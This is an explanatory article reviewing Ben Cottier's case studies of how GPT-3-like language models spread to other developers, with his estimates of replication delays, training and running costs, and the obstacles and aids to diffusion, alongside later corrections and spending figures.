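# Ben Cottier's case studies of how GPT-3-like language models spread

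## The question Cottier asked and the models that followed GPT-3

In December 2022, Ben Cottier, then a fellow at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, published *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a sequence of posts on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. He wanted to know which developers other than OpenAI had obtained language models like GPT-3, how they did it, how long they took and what helped or hindered them. He hoped the answers would guide efforts to reduce the risks of much more capable AI.

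OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. It is a neural network with 175 billion parameters, or weights, which are the learned numbers that determine its output. It learnt by predicting the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Given a few examples in its input, it could translate, answer questions or do three-digit arithmetic without retraining. OpenAI sold access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send text to the model and get text back while the weights stay on the company's servers. The API brought in revenue and let OpenAI review what customers were building, limit how fast they used the model and make copying harder. Anyone who has a model's weights can run, copy and retrain it for any purpose, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

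Cottier used "artifacts" for the products of AI research (trained models, code, datasets, algorithmic insights) and "diffusion" for their spread from one actor to others. He was concerned with transformative AI, meaning possible future AI whose effect would match or exceed that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. He argued that diffusion affects when such AI arrives, who leads in developing it, by what margin, and how many others are close enough to compete. Even the leading developer gains from what its rivals publish, since no single team will find every necessary insight first. Followers gain more because they can stay close behind at lower cost, or overtake the leader. He thought a crowded field makes developers less willing to slow down for safety and makes agreement among them harder.

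Cottier also listed benefits of diffusion. Outsiders can scrutinise a leading developer's work more easily when they have similar models, safety researchers get realistic systems to study, and more people can build defences against misuse. The groups that released open models gave similar reasons. Meta's researchers wanted work to be reproducible and a wider range of people to study the effects of large models. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, held that access to weights is critical for safety research and for studying what happens inside a network. Cottier's best guess was that diffusion does net harm by default, because more people work on capabilities than on scrutiny or safety, but he acknowledged that he had not thought the question through.

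### Mechanisms, a threshold and nine cases

Cottier studied four of the ways a developer can acquire an artifact. In open publication, the artifact's creators make it public or allow someone else to. Replication means training a model of identical architecture from scratch and coming within 2% of the original's benchmark performance. Incremental research means making a small change to an existing method and getting a comparable or better artifact. In multiple discovery, two actors reach the same result independently. This matters because publishing a result does little to speed its spread if it was about to appear elsewhere.

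Incremental research is an odd item on this list because no artifact changes hands. Cottier included it because a team that can build a variant of GPT-3 could probably have built GPT-3, and because exact copies were so rare that he would otherwise have had little to study. He left out leaks, theft and extortion because he found no sign of them in his cases, though he recognised that thieves would not publish what they had done.

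His category of "GPT-3-like model" covers dense networks that learnt to predict text using at least 1E+23 FLOP (10 to the power of 23 arithmetic operations) and enough data to roughly follow known scaling laws, the empirical regularities that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and computation. A common approximation for training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. For GPT-3 that gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.1E+23. "Dense" means that the whole network is active for every token. Google's GLaM therefore falls outside the category, although the *List of large language models* puts its training at 5,600 petaFLOP-days against GPT-3's 3,640. (A petaFLOP-day is a day's work at 10 to the power of 15 operations a second.)

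Compute is a rough proxy for quality because developers can waste it, and at least one model on Cottier's list, Google's LaMDA-PT, was probably worse than GPT-3 overall. But benchmark results are hard to compare, since papers report different benchmarks in different formats, and often in different languages. GovAI's *Trends in China's LLMs* covers 26 large Chinese models. Many were trained and tested only in Chinese, so there was no common benchmark for ranking them against GPT-3.

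The project took about 500 hours, according to the Rethink Priorities summary, and most of the research took place between April and August 2022. Cottier filtered an existing database of machine-learning systems for language models above his threshold, asked experts which models he had missed and went through a list of Chinese models. This survey, which ran to 1 September 2022, found 13 GPT-3-like models, including GPT-3 itself. He studied nine models in depth, choosing them by their similarity to GPT-3, by how much GPT-3 seemed to have influenced them and by whether their makers had set out to copy it. Two of the nine, PanGu-alpha and GPT-NeoX-20B, fall below the threshold, but he kept them because they looked like failed attempts at a GPT-3-like model.

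Cottier also interviewed or wrote to about 30 people, roughly 13 of them governance researchers and 17 with experience building large language models. He mostly failed to get information from the developers of the nine models; only people behind GPT-NeoX-20B, Gopher and BLOOM supplied any directly. Much of the record therefore rests on papers, press releases and estimates. He put the details in a public database, which he warns is incomplete and does not always use the most reliable sources available.

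### The record up to September 2022

| Model | Developer | Produced | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Quality against GPT-3 | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | by May 2020 | May 2020 | 3.1E+23 | – | nobody outside; API |
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei, Peking University and partners | around December 2020 | 2021 | 5.0E+22 | clearly worse | not public at full size |
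| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | 5.0E+23 | better | nobody outside |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | by May 2021 | May 2021 | about 5E+23, uncertain | even odds of being at least as good | not widely available |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | about June 2021 | August 2021 | at least 1E+23 | roughly similar | nobody outside; API |
| PaLM | Google | about November 2021 | April 2022 | at least 1E+23 | much better | nobody outside |
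| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | January 2022 | February 2022 | 5E+22 to 9E+22 | worse | anyone |
| OPT-175B | Meta AI Research | by May 2022 | May 2022 | at least 1E+23 | 2 points worse on benchmarks; disputed | researchers, on approval |
| BLOOM | BigScience | by July 2022 | July 2022 | at least 1E+23 | about 2 points worse; disputed | anyone |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, Zhipu.AI | by August 2022 | August 2022 | at least 1E+23 | probably better | accounts conflict |

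In the table, "at least 1E+23" means that the model met Cottier's threshold. Gopher's figure is converted from the 5,833 petaFLOP-days given in the *List of large language models*. HyperCLOVA's figure is uncertain. One public database listed 5.4E+22, which would put the model below the threshold, but applying the approximation above to Naver's announcement gives 6.85E+23. Cottier settled on a value near the higher figure. For GPT-NeoX-20B, he used 5.0E+22 in one place and 9.3E+22 in another, both below the threshold.

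The survey's other five models are LaMDA-PT, DeepMind's Chinchilla, Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and NVIDIA, and two Chinese models, Inspur's Yuan 1.0 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Cottier inferred the quality of the Chinese models from their likely training compute and did not compare test scores.

How long did it take to catch up with GPT-3? The record supports at least four answers.

DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind published nothing about Gopher for another year, so an outsider who relied on papers would have learnt of it only 19 months after GPT-3.

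The South Korean internet company Naver announced the first similar model, HyperCLOVA, about 12 months after GPT-3, but Cottier was only 50% confident that it matched GPT-3. If it did not, the next candidate is Jurassic-1-Jumbo, from the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs, at about 15 months.

A declared replication took 23 months. GPT-3's paper dates from the end of May 2020, and Meta published OPT-175B at the start of May 2022. In the table that opens the Rethink Priorities summary, Cottier files OPT-175B under "open-sourced", which is generous. Meta released versions of up to 66 billion parameters freely, but it gave the full model only to researchers who applied and could show an affiliation and relevant publications. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people would qualify, with a 90% CI of 200 to 3,000. (A 90% CI, here and throughout his work, is a range that he thought 90% likely to contain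 the true value.)

The first GPT-3-like model that anyone could download came about 26 months after GPT-3. In July 2022 BigScience, an open collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, released BLOOM, which required 329 gigabytes of storage. Cottier was 80% confident that no other GPT-3-like weights had been widely available before that month. He knew of one possible exception, YaLM from the Russian company Yandex, but excluded it because he guessed that a model with 100 billion parameters would be weaker.

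Cottier contradicts himself about GLM-130B, writing in one part of the summary that anyone can download it and in another that the weights require approval. Tsinghua promised public weights when it announced the model in August 2022, but in October Cottier found an application form much like Meta's. A reader of the sequence dated the model's release for download to August.

Cottier found only two projects that clearly aimed to replicate GPT-3, Meta's and EleutherAI's. Between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, other developers built nine GPT-3-like models through incremental research, and they made none of the weights widely available. The organisations best able to copy GPT-3 had little reason to, because they could build their own models, so the date of the first replica depended heavily on when a well-funded group wanted one. The gap between seven months and 23 therefore does not measure how much harder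 copying is than improving.

### Whether OPT-175B counts as a replication

The 23-month figure also depends on OPT-175B being as good as Meta's researchers reported. Cottier averaged accuracy over the 14 benchmarks that had scores for both OPT-175B and GPT-3, some with worked examples in the input and some without. OPT-175B's average was about two percentage points lower, just within his limit.

Cottier called that limit somewhat arbitrary, and he chose it partly because Meta's researchers had described their model, OPT-175B, as "comparable" to GPT-3. Relying on Meta's own claim in this way makes the limit a weak test. His 90% CI for OPT-175B's shortfall ran from one to five points, and most of that range fell outside the limit. The evidence for BLOOM was even weaker. BLOOM and OPT-175B each averaged about 47% on the tasks that BigScience had run on both models, and Cottier inferred from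 this that BLOOM trailed GPT-3 by a similar margin, with a range of one to ten points.

Soon after publication, readers objected that practitioners found OPT-175B much worse than GPT-3 in actual use, and that some preferred even GPT-NeoX-20B, a model about a ninth of its size. One of these readers suggested, as a possible defence of OPT-175B, that OpenAI had kept improving GPT-3, so people in late 2022 were comparing Meta's model with something better than the 2020 original. Cottier doubted that this mattered much, since the benchmark comparison had mostly used the 2020 scores. This does not fully answer the point, because the practitioners' impressions could well have come from the newer versions. He still conceded the main issue, writing that if he were starting again he would probably not class OPT-175B as a successful replication. In January 2023 he added a note that both OPT-175B and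 BLOOM were very likely to be significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. He gave no figure for how far either model fell short, and for lack of time he left the rest of the text as it was.

If OPT-175B does not count, the survey contains no successful replication, and the 23 months become at least about 27, the time from GPT-3's paper to the survey's closing date. The 23 months also measured how long it took for an equally good model to appear whose weights outsiders could obtain. GLM-130B is the natural substitute there, at about 26 months. Its developers reported that it beat GPT-3 by about one point on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects), four on LAMBADA (a test of predicting a passage's last word) and nine on a set of varied tasks called BIG-bench-lite. Cottier, who spent about two hours on the model, suspected them of picking favourable results but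 still thought it better than GPT-3.

The delays of seven months for Gopher and twelve for HyperCLOVA do not depend on any of this. BLOOM's 26 months is still valid, but only as the wait for a freely downloadable model of GPT-3's size and approximate training compute. OPT-175B and BLOOM still count as "GPT-3-like" whatever their quality, since Cottier defined the category by compute.

### Who built these models, and who may have done so unseen

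In the Rethink Priorities summary, Cottier said he was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company with more than $10 million in capital and machine-learning research among its main activities, working either alone or with a university or state body. He knew of none that academics, very small companies, independent groups or state laboratories had built by themselves.

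The individual cases mostly support this. AI21 Labs, one of the smaller companies on the list, had raised a reported $34.5 million before it announced its model. BLOOM is only an apparent exception, because Hugging Face, an AI company that had reportedly raised $40 million, started the project and led the engineering, while French state agencies supplied the computing. In China, the government-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory supported Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan in a similar way. Cottier concluded that states preferred sponsoring capable organisations to assembling their own teams.

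GLM-130B fits the rule less clearly. A university group developed it and the start-up Zhipu.AI paid for the computing, but Cottier found no figure for Zhipu.AI's capital. He assumed the company had more than $10 million because it had been able to sponsor the training. That reasoning is circular, since it uses the model's existence as evidence for the rule the model is supposed to illustrate.

American developers built five of the 13 models, Chinese developers built three, and DeepMind in London built two. The other three came one each from South Korea, Israel and the BigScience collaboration. American organisations had a larger share in Epoch AI's later count, *tracking large scale ai models*, developing 43 of 81 large models.

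These models were all publicly announced. Cottier thought it plausible that intelligence agencies had run secret projects, though he knew of none and did not try to estimate the odds. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, is a likelier omission. One commenter on the sequence guessed that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally by the middle of that year, about six months after it was founded. The *List of large language models* gives this guess some indirect support. It includes an Anthropic model dated December 2021 with 52 billion parameters and 400 billion training tokens, or about 1.2E+23 FLOP by the usual approximation. The model is not among Cottier's 13, although this is above his threshold.

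Anthropic's absence does not affect Cottier's claim about company size, because Anthropic had far more than $10 million, but it does affect his account of how models spread. The commenter pointed out that when people who built GPT-3 went on to build its equal elsewhere, the knowledge moved with the staff, which is a different sort of diffusion. The commenter also thought that Redwood Research, a small safety organisation that had never trained a large language model from scratch, could probably reproduce GPT-3 if it needed to, because some of its employees had also worked at OpenAI.

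## Calculations of what it cost to train and run such a model

Nearly every developer on Cottier's list was backed by at least $10 million. To judge how much of a barrier money was, he estimated what OpenAI had spent on computing for GPT-3 and what Meta had spent on OPT-175B two years later.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12M (90% CI: $5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
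| All compute for the project | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project start to finished model | 92 days | 78 days |

Cottier multiplied the cost of the final training run, which produces the finished model, by about three (90% CI: 2 to 5) to allow for experiments and failed attempts. He chose that multiplier by intuition and on the advice of one researcher at an industrial laboratory. The researcher thought that preliminary work almost certainly took at least as much compute as the final run, and would not have been shocked by ten times as much for a team starting from scratch. EleutherAI had spent only a third of its compute for GPT-NeoX-20B on preliminary work, but Stella Biderman, one of the project's leading contributors, told Cottier that the team had already trained several smaller models and had "probably got a bit lucky". The totals in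 the table are more than three times the cost of the final runs, apparently because they are averages of lopsided ranges.

Cottier measured the size of each core team by counting the people its paper credited with building the model or testing it on the main benchmarks. He put the margin of error on these counts at about 50% either way. On some projects a handful of people did most of the work. Sid Black made most of the contributions to GPT-NeoX-20B, and BLOOM's engineering group was "probably three" people, according to Stas Bekman, who seems to have led it. Cottier estimated that an average team would have needed ten people to replicate GPT-3 by May 2022 (90% CI: 4 to 20), with about 40% of them working on the training infrastructure.

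### Why the second model cost a seventh as much

Cottier attributed most of the sevenfold fall in cost to better chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA's V100, which can perform at most 125 trillion operations a second. Meta used the A100, which can perform up to 312 trillion, 2.5 times as many, and cost about the same to rent on Google Cloud in 2022. Cottier also counted the A100's larger memory, which lets a model fit on fewer chips, and estimated a total advantage of up to sixfold.

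In a later comment, he added a cause he had left out, utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that a developer achieves in practice. The reported figures were 21% for GPT-3 and 47% for OPT-175B, a factor of 2.2. Multiplying this by his factor of six would give more than 13, which is far too high because it counts memory separately from utilisation. The number of chip-hours in a training run depends on the operations required, the chip's top speed and the utilisation, so extra memory saves money only by raising utilisation.

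Speed and utilisation together account for a factor of about 5.6 (2.5 × 2.2) in the sevenfold fall in cost. A difference in price would have to account for the remaining factor of 1.3, and Cottier's totals do imply about $3.60 an hour for a V100 and $2.90 for an A100. His explanation therefore accounts for nearly all of the fall, though utilisation mattered almost as much as the faster chip. The sevenfold figure is uncertain, because his range for GPT-3 allows anything from a threefold to a nineteenfold fall, and he was unsure whether developers measured utilisation in the same way.

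### A much lower figure for GPT-3

Cottier returned to the question after moving to Epoch AI. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the hardware cost of GPT-3's whole development at about $4 million, a twelfth of his earlier figure of $49 million.

Part of the gap arises because the estimates define cost differently. The 2024 method counts only the value a project's chips lose while it is using them, about 28% a year. Costing the same work at rental prices gave results about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues also lowered the multiplier for experiments and failed runs to 2.2 (90% CI: 1.2 to 4). These two changes explain a factor of about three. Much of the remaining factor of four probably comes from the rental price, since the 2024 work used rates for three-year commitments and $3.60 an hour looks like an undiscounted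 rate. Even so, the two estimates are hard to reconcile, because the team considered its hardware costs accurate to within a factor of three or four, and four times $4 million only just reaches the bottom of the 2022 range.

The cost estimate for OPT-175B is better supported because Meta published the model's training logbook. It records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million, which is within Cottier's 2022 range. Meta's researchers put the cost of the whole project at roughly double that of the main run, which would be about $4 million, at the bottom of Cottier's range for the total.

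By the 2024 method, the final run of OPT-175B cost $0.7 million. Dividing GPT-3's $4 million by 2.2 gives about $1.8 million for its final run, so on this basis the cost fell less than threefold. One likely reason is that the V100 had already lost much of its value by 2020, so using it added less to the cost of a run. The sevenfold fall is best read as a fall in the cost of renting the hardware.

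Rental cost is also the more useful measure of who could have copied GPT-3, because a newcomer must rent chips or buy them outright and cannot pay only for depreciation. Cottier and colleagues found that buying the hardware cost 10 to 100 times as much as the depreciation from a training run. They also counted staff costs, which the 2022 figures leave out. Pay and equity for researchers and engineers made up 29% to 49% of development cost for the four models they examined, including GPT-3 and OPT-175B.

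### Trading skill for money

A skilled team wastes less compute, so the price of a replica depends on who is building it. With 20% utilisation, full rental prices and half the compute lost to restarts, Cottier's calculator gave $8.1 million for a final run on A100s. With 50% utilisation, a team's own hardware and no interruptions, it gave $0.5 million. He turned this into a simple formula:

B = K × Q × C × D / U

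- B is the total budget for compute, in dollars.
- K is the project's total compute divided by the compute of the final run.
- Q is the number of operations in the final run, 3.14E+23 for GPT-3.
- C is the price of an operation on a rented chip running at top speed. For an A100 on Google Cloud, at $2.93 an hour, it comes to about $0.0026 per petaFLOP (1E+15 operations).
- D is the fraction of the full rental price that the team pays. It is 1 for a customer with no commitment and 0.63 with a one-year commitment. For a team that owns its chips, Cottier assumed 0.3.
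- U is utilisation.

Cottier grouped the three quantities he expected to improve with skill into a "talent factor", U / (K × D). Rearranging the formula shows that this factor must equal Q × C / B. For GPT-3, Q × C is about $820,000, the cost of a flawless final training run at the full rental price. A team with $1 million therefore needs a talent factor of 0.82, and one with $10 million needs 0.082.

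To reach 0.82, a team could combine 50% utilisation, a final run that uses half of all the compute (K = 2) and its own chips, which gives 0.5 / (2 × 0.3) = 0.83. Cottier thought only the top laboratories could manage this, and the only example he knew of utilisation that high was Google's PaLM. A team with $10 million could use 30% utilisation, four-fifths of the compute for preliminary work (K = 5) and a one-year rental contract, which gives 0.3 / (5 × 0.63) = 0.095. He thought four people could do this if they had two years' full-time experience between them of training models with billions of parameters. An intermediate budget of $3 million requires 0.27, which he thought suited a start-up with at least $10 million in capital and four engineers who each had a year of such experience.

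In his summary, Cottier was more cautious and put the cost for the top laboratories at $2 million (90% CI: $0.5 million to $5 million). He kept his estimate of $10 million ($3 million to $30 million) for the four-person team. He was more than 80% confident that Google Research, DeepMind and OpenAI belonged in the top group, and thought Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Baidu each had at least a 10% chance of belonging to it.

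The name "talent factor" is misleading, because one part of it, D, measures access to cheap hardware. Cottier defended including D by arguing that the best teams tend to work where the data centres are. But the $1 million team's factor is almost nine times the $10 million team's, and owning chips accounts for a little over a twofold difference within that, which a brilliant group without a data centre would not get.

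Cottier also admitted that utilisation does not rise linearly with experience, and that his formula omits calendar time, the extra hours beginners need and the difficulty of setting up an organisation. He based his descriptions of the teams on intuition, drawing mainly on PaLM at one end and GPT-NeoX-20B at the other. EleutherAI's small team reported 38% utilisation, higher than he assumed for his four hypothetical engineers, although the cloud company CoreWeave supplied its hardware. He was 70% confident in his broad conclusions, allowing for both budget and talent to be off by a factor of two.

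### A cheaper route to the same prediction error

All these figures assume that a copy needs as much compute as the original. In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published scaling laws which implied that it needs much less. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / T^0.28

N is the number of parameters and T the number of training tokens. No model can get below the first term. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more text.

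For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.06 and 0.25, which total about 2.00. Most of the avoidable error comes from the third term, so by this formula GPT-3 was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Cottier looked for the model size and number of tokens that would reach the same loss with the least compute. Compute is roughly 6 × N × T, so he could fix the compute, find the model size with the lowest loss, and then reduce the compute until the lowest loss matched GPT-3's. The result was 15 billion parameters, 1.17 trillion tokens and 1.05E+23 FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute. The final training run would cost about $290,000 on a developer's own hardware (90% CI: $120,000 to $780,000) or $960,000 at full cloud prices.

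The constants in the formula turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart in DeepMind's paper and fitted the formula again. They found two faults. The DeepMind paper had rounded the last exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to inflate the third term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. The corrected formula is:

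L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / T^0.3658

Repeating Cottier's calculation with these constants roughly halves the saving. A further refit, in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), nearly removes it.

| Constants | GPT-3's predicted loss | Parameters of cheapest equal | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded (used by Cottier) | 2.00 | 15 billion | 1.17 trillion | 1.05E+23 | 3.0 times |
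| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.98 | 20 billion | 1.06 trillion | 1.31E+23 | 2.4 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.01 | 41 billion | 0.78 trillion | 1.92E+23 | 1.6 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 2.04 | 79 billion | 0.55 trillion | 2.60E+23 | 1.2 times |

The third row is more believable than Cottier's. It implies about 19 tokens per parameter, close to the 20 that DeepMind used for Chinchilla, the model it built to test its scaling laws, whereas Cottier's solution implies 78. The last row's fit uses 217 training runs, all below 1E+21 FLOP, so applying it to GPT-3 means extrapolating to more than 300 times that much compute. The other fits also extrapolate well beyond their data.

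Cottier knew that equal loss does not guarantee equal performance on tasks, but he gave two pieces of evidence that the method was reasonable. Chinchilla clearly beat Gopher with the same compute, and AlexaTM 20B, a model of roughly the size and training length he had calculated, beat GPT-3 on two benchmarks. Both results support the general point that smaller models trained on more text do better, but they don't show how large the saving is.

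The correction matters most for small developers. Cottier concluded that EleutherAI could probably match GPT-3 by December 2022 if it collected about a trillion tokens, since it had already trained GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, matching GPT-3 would take a model with twice as many parameters and two to four times the compute, depending on which of Cottier's figures for GPT-NeoX-20B is right. The final training run would cost about $530,000 on owned hardware or $1.8 million at full cloud prices. Cottier also used the threefold saving in his forecast of how many more developers would follow.

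### Running a model someone else has trained

Anyone who can download a model doesn't have to pay to train it. Cottier calculated that one rented server with eight A100s could run BLOOM for $10 an hour, producing about 150 million English words a day for $240. The same number of words from OpenAI's API cost about $4,000. This comparison favors BLOOM because it ignores that BLOOM was the weaker model and assumes the server is in constant use. At these prices, renting was cheaper only for someone who needed more than about nine million words a day.

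Cottier estimated that 5,000 people had the skill to set this up themselves (90% CI: 100 to 45,000). He started from two million computer science graduates in the American workforce, scaled that up to the world's population and took the top 1%. He assumed that 1% of those knew enough machine learning to succeed within three months. He based the upper limit on BLOOM's download count, about 15,000 a month for three months.

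One reader called this a serious underestimate. The reader had got Galactica, a model with 120 billion parameters, running in about five hours for $10, and thought that far fewer people would want to do it than could. Cottier, who had not tried to run BLOOM himself, conceded that it might be close to "plug-and-play" on the right server. An earlier draft gave a higher number, which he lowered after someone at an AI laboratory, who was not a machine-learning practitioner, objected. The reader's experience is better evidence than the chain of percentages, and downloads cannot set an upper limit on how many people have the skill, because they depend on interest. The objection doesn't affect Cottier's separate guess that 10 to 1,000 people would actually learn to run BLOOM and use it.

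He then estimated the cost of two large uses. The first is a disinformation campaign that produces as much text as 1% of Twitter's daily traffic, or about 6.7 million tweets. Using BLOOM, this would cost $160,000 a year in compute (90% CI: $88,000 to $260,000), plus about $250,000 in wages. In 2021, Buchanan and colleagues had estimated tens of millions of dollars a year for a similar campaign. Cottier attributed a factor of about twelve in the difference to their assumptions of older chips and less compact number formats. The second use is a coding assistant of GPT-3's size that makes a million programmers between 1% and 10% more productive. This would cost $2 million a year in compute ($260,000 to $8.4 million), plus $500,000 in wages.

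Cottier combined the scenarios to estimate the cost of the largest deployment that someone would find worth paying for, and got $1.3 million. He raised this to $2.6 million because two industry sources attributed 80% to 90% of machine-learning costs to inference (running finished models), though he distrusted both sources. He compared this with $13 million for developing a replica and concluded that the largest deployment would cost 20% as much as development (90% CI: 10% to 68%).

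The method was visibly flawed, because its estimate for the largest viable deployment, $1.3 million, was lower than the $2 million for the coding assistant, one of the deployments used to calculate it. Cottier also compared the cost of one year of service with the whole cost of development.

### The retraction and what companies have spent since

On 25 February 2023 Cottier withdrew the claim. He now thought that the most commercially successful language models used much more compute in total for deployment than for development. He cited papers from Facebook and Google. Facebook divided the power capacity of its AI systems into 10% for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference. Google had used about three-fifths of its machine-learning energy for inference in each of three years. These figures cover all of each company's machine learning, and power and energy track compute only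 approximately. Neither company was yet serving a chatbot to the public on a large scale, so the figures are indirect evidence about language models.

Later spending figures for language-model companies are more mixed on whether running models costs more than developing them. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference compute that year. Serving users thus cost more than three times as much as the final runs but only 36% as much as research and development. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI gives $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference, which is 66% as much.

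Both percentages fall inside Cottier's original range of 10% to 68%, the second only just. This does not confirm his first estimate, because that concerned a single model. A growing company spends its research budget on future models and its inference budget on those already on sale, so its annual accounts make deployment look small relative to development. OpenAI's spending also understates inference on its models, because Microsoft runs some of it on its own machines, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains. Still, deployment takes much more compute than development at these companies only if development means just the final training run.

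The same accounts provide a check on Cottier's multiplier of three for preliminary work. According to Epoch AI, final training runs took about 10% of research and development compute at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.AI) and 23% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. Those shares correspond to multipliers of roughly ten, eight and four. These are too high for a single model because they include basic research and abandoned ideas. But they suggest that finding out what works costs a leading developer far more than training the final model, and Epoch AI infers that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce the result for a fraction of the price.

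By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly a thousand times Cottier's estimate for the whole of GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* records that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals combine research, training and inference, so one cannot tell from them whether the balance among the three has changed.

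Cottier had used the 20% figure to argue that governance should focus on who can develop models, since deployment was cheaper and harder to control. He kept that conclusion after the retraction. He argued that a developer must pay for most of a training run before it has anything to use, whereas a deployment can start small and grow with its revenue. He also thought that helping others develop models speeds up AI progress more than helping them deploy models. In his view, much of the danger lies in AI systems pursuing goals of their own, and limiting deployment would do less to prevent that than limiting development.

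Cottier's own numbers support the first argument, since running BLOOM for a day costs $240 and even a cheap training run costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the argument applies mainly to small users. If serving millions of people takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, chip suppliers could also restrict the largest deployments. The 20% estimate had made that option look unpromising.

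## Interviews and estimates on what sped diffusion up or slowed it

Cottier calculated the price of a GPT-3-like model, but this didn't show whether money held other developers back, so he assessed that using interviews, correspondence and his own judgement. He ranked access to compute as the largest obstacle, followed by engineering expertise. Among the factors that made development easier or more likely, he ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first, then sponsored compute, then free software for training large models.

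One argument for the importance of compute is its cost. Cottier estimated that an average project spent about $1.7 million on salaries and 16 times as much on compute (90% CI: 3 to 81). Elsewhere he put compute at 87% of the two combined, a ratio of only about seven. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 cost perhaps $660,000, about a thirtieth of the compute bill. But he acknowledged that salaries are a poor measure of how scarce a skill is, because a project may have the money for engineers and still fail to find them.

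The people Cottier consulted stressed engineering. Iulia Turc, a former Google software engineer who had worked on language models, said that companies had an advantage over universities because designing a model is very different from training it across many machines. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought the main bottleneck in universities was hiring engineers to build the code, since that work does not fit doctoral students' incentives.

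According to the Rethink Priorities summary, DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data, and lacked only the insight that such models were useful and improved predictably with scale. Cottier's ranking of obstacles therefore applies to other developers.

Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with developers, compares GPT-3 with GPT-2. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first held back the largest version, but outsiders could download a similar model within four to seven months. Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany, largely replicated GPT-2 in about 200 hours, using about $43,000 of computing that Google gave him. GPT-3 took more than 100 times as much compute as GPT-2, and about two years after OpenAI trained it, nobody had released a model that matched it.

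The comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3 supports Cottier's emphasis on compute, with two qualifications. First, OpenAI had published GPT-2's model code and smaller versions of the model, but did neither for GPT-3. Second, scale makes the engineering harder, so some of the shortage of expertise was a consequence of the amount of compute. Leahy told Shevlane that GPT-2 generally fitted on a single chip, whereas developers had to split GPT-3 across many machines, which he could not have managed alone.

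### EleutherAI and the shortage of chips

EleutherAI set out to copy GPT-3 but stopped at a model a ninth of the size, which makes it the best test of the claim about compute. Cottier blamed a lack of GPUs, the graphics processors most developers use to train their models. CoreWeave, which supplied EleutherAI's GPUs, had a limited budget and could not get all the chips it wanted.

Leahy, by then a leading member of EleutherAI, gave Shevlane a similar account. The group first relied on a Google programme that lends researchers its AI chips, called TPUs, but Google could not spare enough for long enough. By December 2020 the group was ready to give up on a model of GPT-3's size. Then CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company that was moving into cloud computing, proposed a deal. EleutherAI would test hardware and work out what training such a model required, CoreWeave would buy the chips,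 and EleutherAI could give the finished model away. In April 2021 Leahy said that hardware was still the bottleneck, because the hundreds of GPUs CoreWeave had ordered were not arriving. EleutherAI's *Announcing 20B* (2022) also mentions months of shipping delays, along with technical trouble and tedious debugging.

A participant known as cfoster0 says that members also chose not to race, a reason Cottier leaves out. If so, the group's stopping point reflects what its members wanted as well as what they could get, and it is weaker evidence of how far a determined team could have gone. Leahy described the chip shortage while it was happening, so the shortage itself is not in doubt. It is less certain that more chips would have produced a replica. Sid Black, the lead contributor, put the chance that the team had the necessary skill at 40% to 50%. Cottier thought this overconfident and said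 only that success by February 2022 was more than 20% likely if the team had had enough compute from the beginning.

His other example, PanGu-alpha, is weaker. Its developers trained the model too little for its size, but Cottier thought it about equally likely that they ran out of time, ran out of money, or hit a technical fault they could not fix.

### Sponsors and shared tools

The two clear cases of sponsorship are EleutherAI, which used CoreWeave's GPUs for free, and BLOOM, which received €3 million from the French research agencies CNRS and GENCI for training on the Jean Zay supercomputer. Cottier noted that such help had so far only brought Western academics, volunteers and small companies to where the leading laboratories had been in 2020. He thought sponsorship could matter more in future, particularly in China, where government-backed laboratories already supported several projects.

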